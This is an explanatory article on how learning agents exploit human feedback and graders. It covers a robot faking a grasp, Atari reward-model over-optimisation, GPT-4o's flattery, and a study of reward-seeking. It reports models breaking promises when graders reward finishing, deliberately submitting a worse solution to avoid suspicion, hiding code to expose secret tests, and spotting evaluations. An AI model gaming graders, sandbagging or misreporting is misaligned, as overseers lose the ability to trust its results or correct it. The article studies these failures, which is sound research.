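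*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the same kind of cost, partly to reduce the supervisor's workload. One weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the size of an action. If the human brakes hard, the agent brakes gently, and neither steers, the two actions point in the same direction and count as identical.

Raising the penalty also gives the agent more reason to do nothing. In the example above, a penalty of 3 would stop the robot from provoking a takeover. But if failed attempts earned only the penalty, a robot that succeeded less than 23 percent of the time would do better by standing still.

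#### Counting only unaided successes

Q-OIL's two critics still pass back the reward for a rescued success. A stricter rule would give the success reward only when the robot finishes without help. In the plug example, the rescued attempt would then receive no reward, so the mistake at step 4 would get no credit for the expert's recovery.

The stricter rule would make rewards scarce early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds alone. A robot that succeeds unaided once in 20 attempts would wait 20 attempts on average for its first reward. HIL-SERL learns from rescued successes during this period, but the stricter rule would discard them. The critic would also need an input showing whether a human had already taken over, because the same plug position could lead to a reward in one attempt and none in another.

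Deleting the interrupted attempts altogether can mislead the critic in the opposite direction, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias. If a risky movement succeeds half the time and causes a takeover the other half, deleting the takeovers leaves only successes in the data, so the movement looks perfectly safe.

Testing the finished policy without a supervisor avoids these problems and shows whether it depends on help. Most of the robot studies described earlier do this, but the test comes too late to prevent that dependence.

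### Results that only look right

An agent can also learn to satisfy the person or program that judges its work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object in the clips that people compared.

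The people had judged correctly from what they could see. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In a different task, the camera view could lack other information that people need to judge the agent's behavior.

The lid task in *Res-HIL* is a less certain case. HIL-SERL's success rate fell from 100 to 84 percent when success also required one edge to go in first, so about 24 of 150 trials broke that rule. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 2.04 seconds per successful trial compared with 5.98 for Res-HIL.

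Because of discounting, this speed earns a higher return. At seven actions per second and γ = 0.97, a success worth 10 is discounted to about 6.5 after 2.04 seconds and about 2.8 after 5.98 seconds. If the training reward accepted lids pushed straight through, the robot could earn more by using the shortcut. *Res-HIL* does not specify how the training reward treated these lids, so the violations could also be ordinary errors.

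A stricter success test would remove the reward for the shortcut, but it would have to check the movement as well as the result, because a photograph of the lid in place looks the same whichever way the lid went in. Engineers would also have to think of the rule in advance or add it after noticing a violation.

### Optimising a reward model too far

An agent trained with a reward model can find behaviour that the model scores too highly. This is called over-optimisation. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, because on average half of the score is error. An agent that searches harder for high scores also finds larger errors. Training can make this worse by leading the agent into situations that the reward model's training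 labels don't cover.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. A program that knew the true score made most of the comparisons. New comparisons normally arrived throughout training, but for this test the researchers froze a successful reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

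The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As they trained, the reward model's scores rose dramatically while the true game scores collapsed.

The exploitation did not last when new comparisons kept arriving, because the labels soon marked the exploiting behaviour as bad. Performance still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels contained errors. The failure in Pong had a similar cause. The early labels covered only beginner play, so the reward model had learned only part of the true reward.

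New feedback helps only if the labellers recognise the exploit. The grasping robot's method also collected new comparisons during training, but people kept approving a grasp that looked real. Labellers can also create new loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues found that labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant to help the agent, but their preferences created "reward pits", in which it repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

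New labels also take time and money. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Labels from doctors or trained robot operators would cost far more.

### When users reward flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the update made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

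According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

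The case shows that a human signal can distort a large commercial system. It is unclear how much of the distortion came from the ratings, because OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained with all the other changes but without the ratings.

OpenAI's tests had not prevented the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and none of the ones it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users, and OpenAI released it. Such trials track the share of thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, so the test relied partly on the same signal that had caused the problem in training.

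OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each release and let concerns about it block the release, even when other metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be harder to raise through flattery. But that signal arrives later, so it is harder to connect to a particular answer.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

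A language model can also learn about the process that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a monitor or a program that runs tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions, so developers can't tell the two apart by watching their behaviour.

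Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one programming style and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when users prefer A

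A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might act as if users shared it. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular group. It identified the right group in most tests, but models trained to please users sometimes still appeared to favour the grader.

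They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which used reinforcement learning to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training continued. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

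In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
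| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. These figures come from unfinished models whose beliefs were artificially changed, so they don't measure how often the released o3 breaks promises.

Training a model to cheat on tests also increased its reward-seeking. For one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

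Højmark and colleagues also collect cases from other developers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

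The usual defences are weaker against a reward-seeking model. Fresh feedback corrects a model that has learned the wrong rule, but one that seeks reward can adapt to each new rule and keep scoring well. Stricter tests have the same limitation, because the model can treat a safety test as another grader. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised that a choice between users and the grader was a test, and gave the answer that favoured users.

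Reading the model's written reasoning helps only when it mentions the grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Changing the model's beliefs through training avoids announcing the test in the prompt, but few outsiders can retrain the leading commercial systems.
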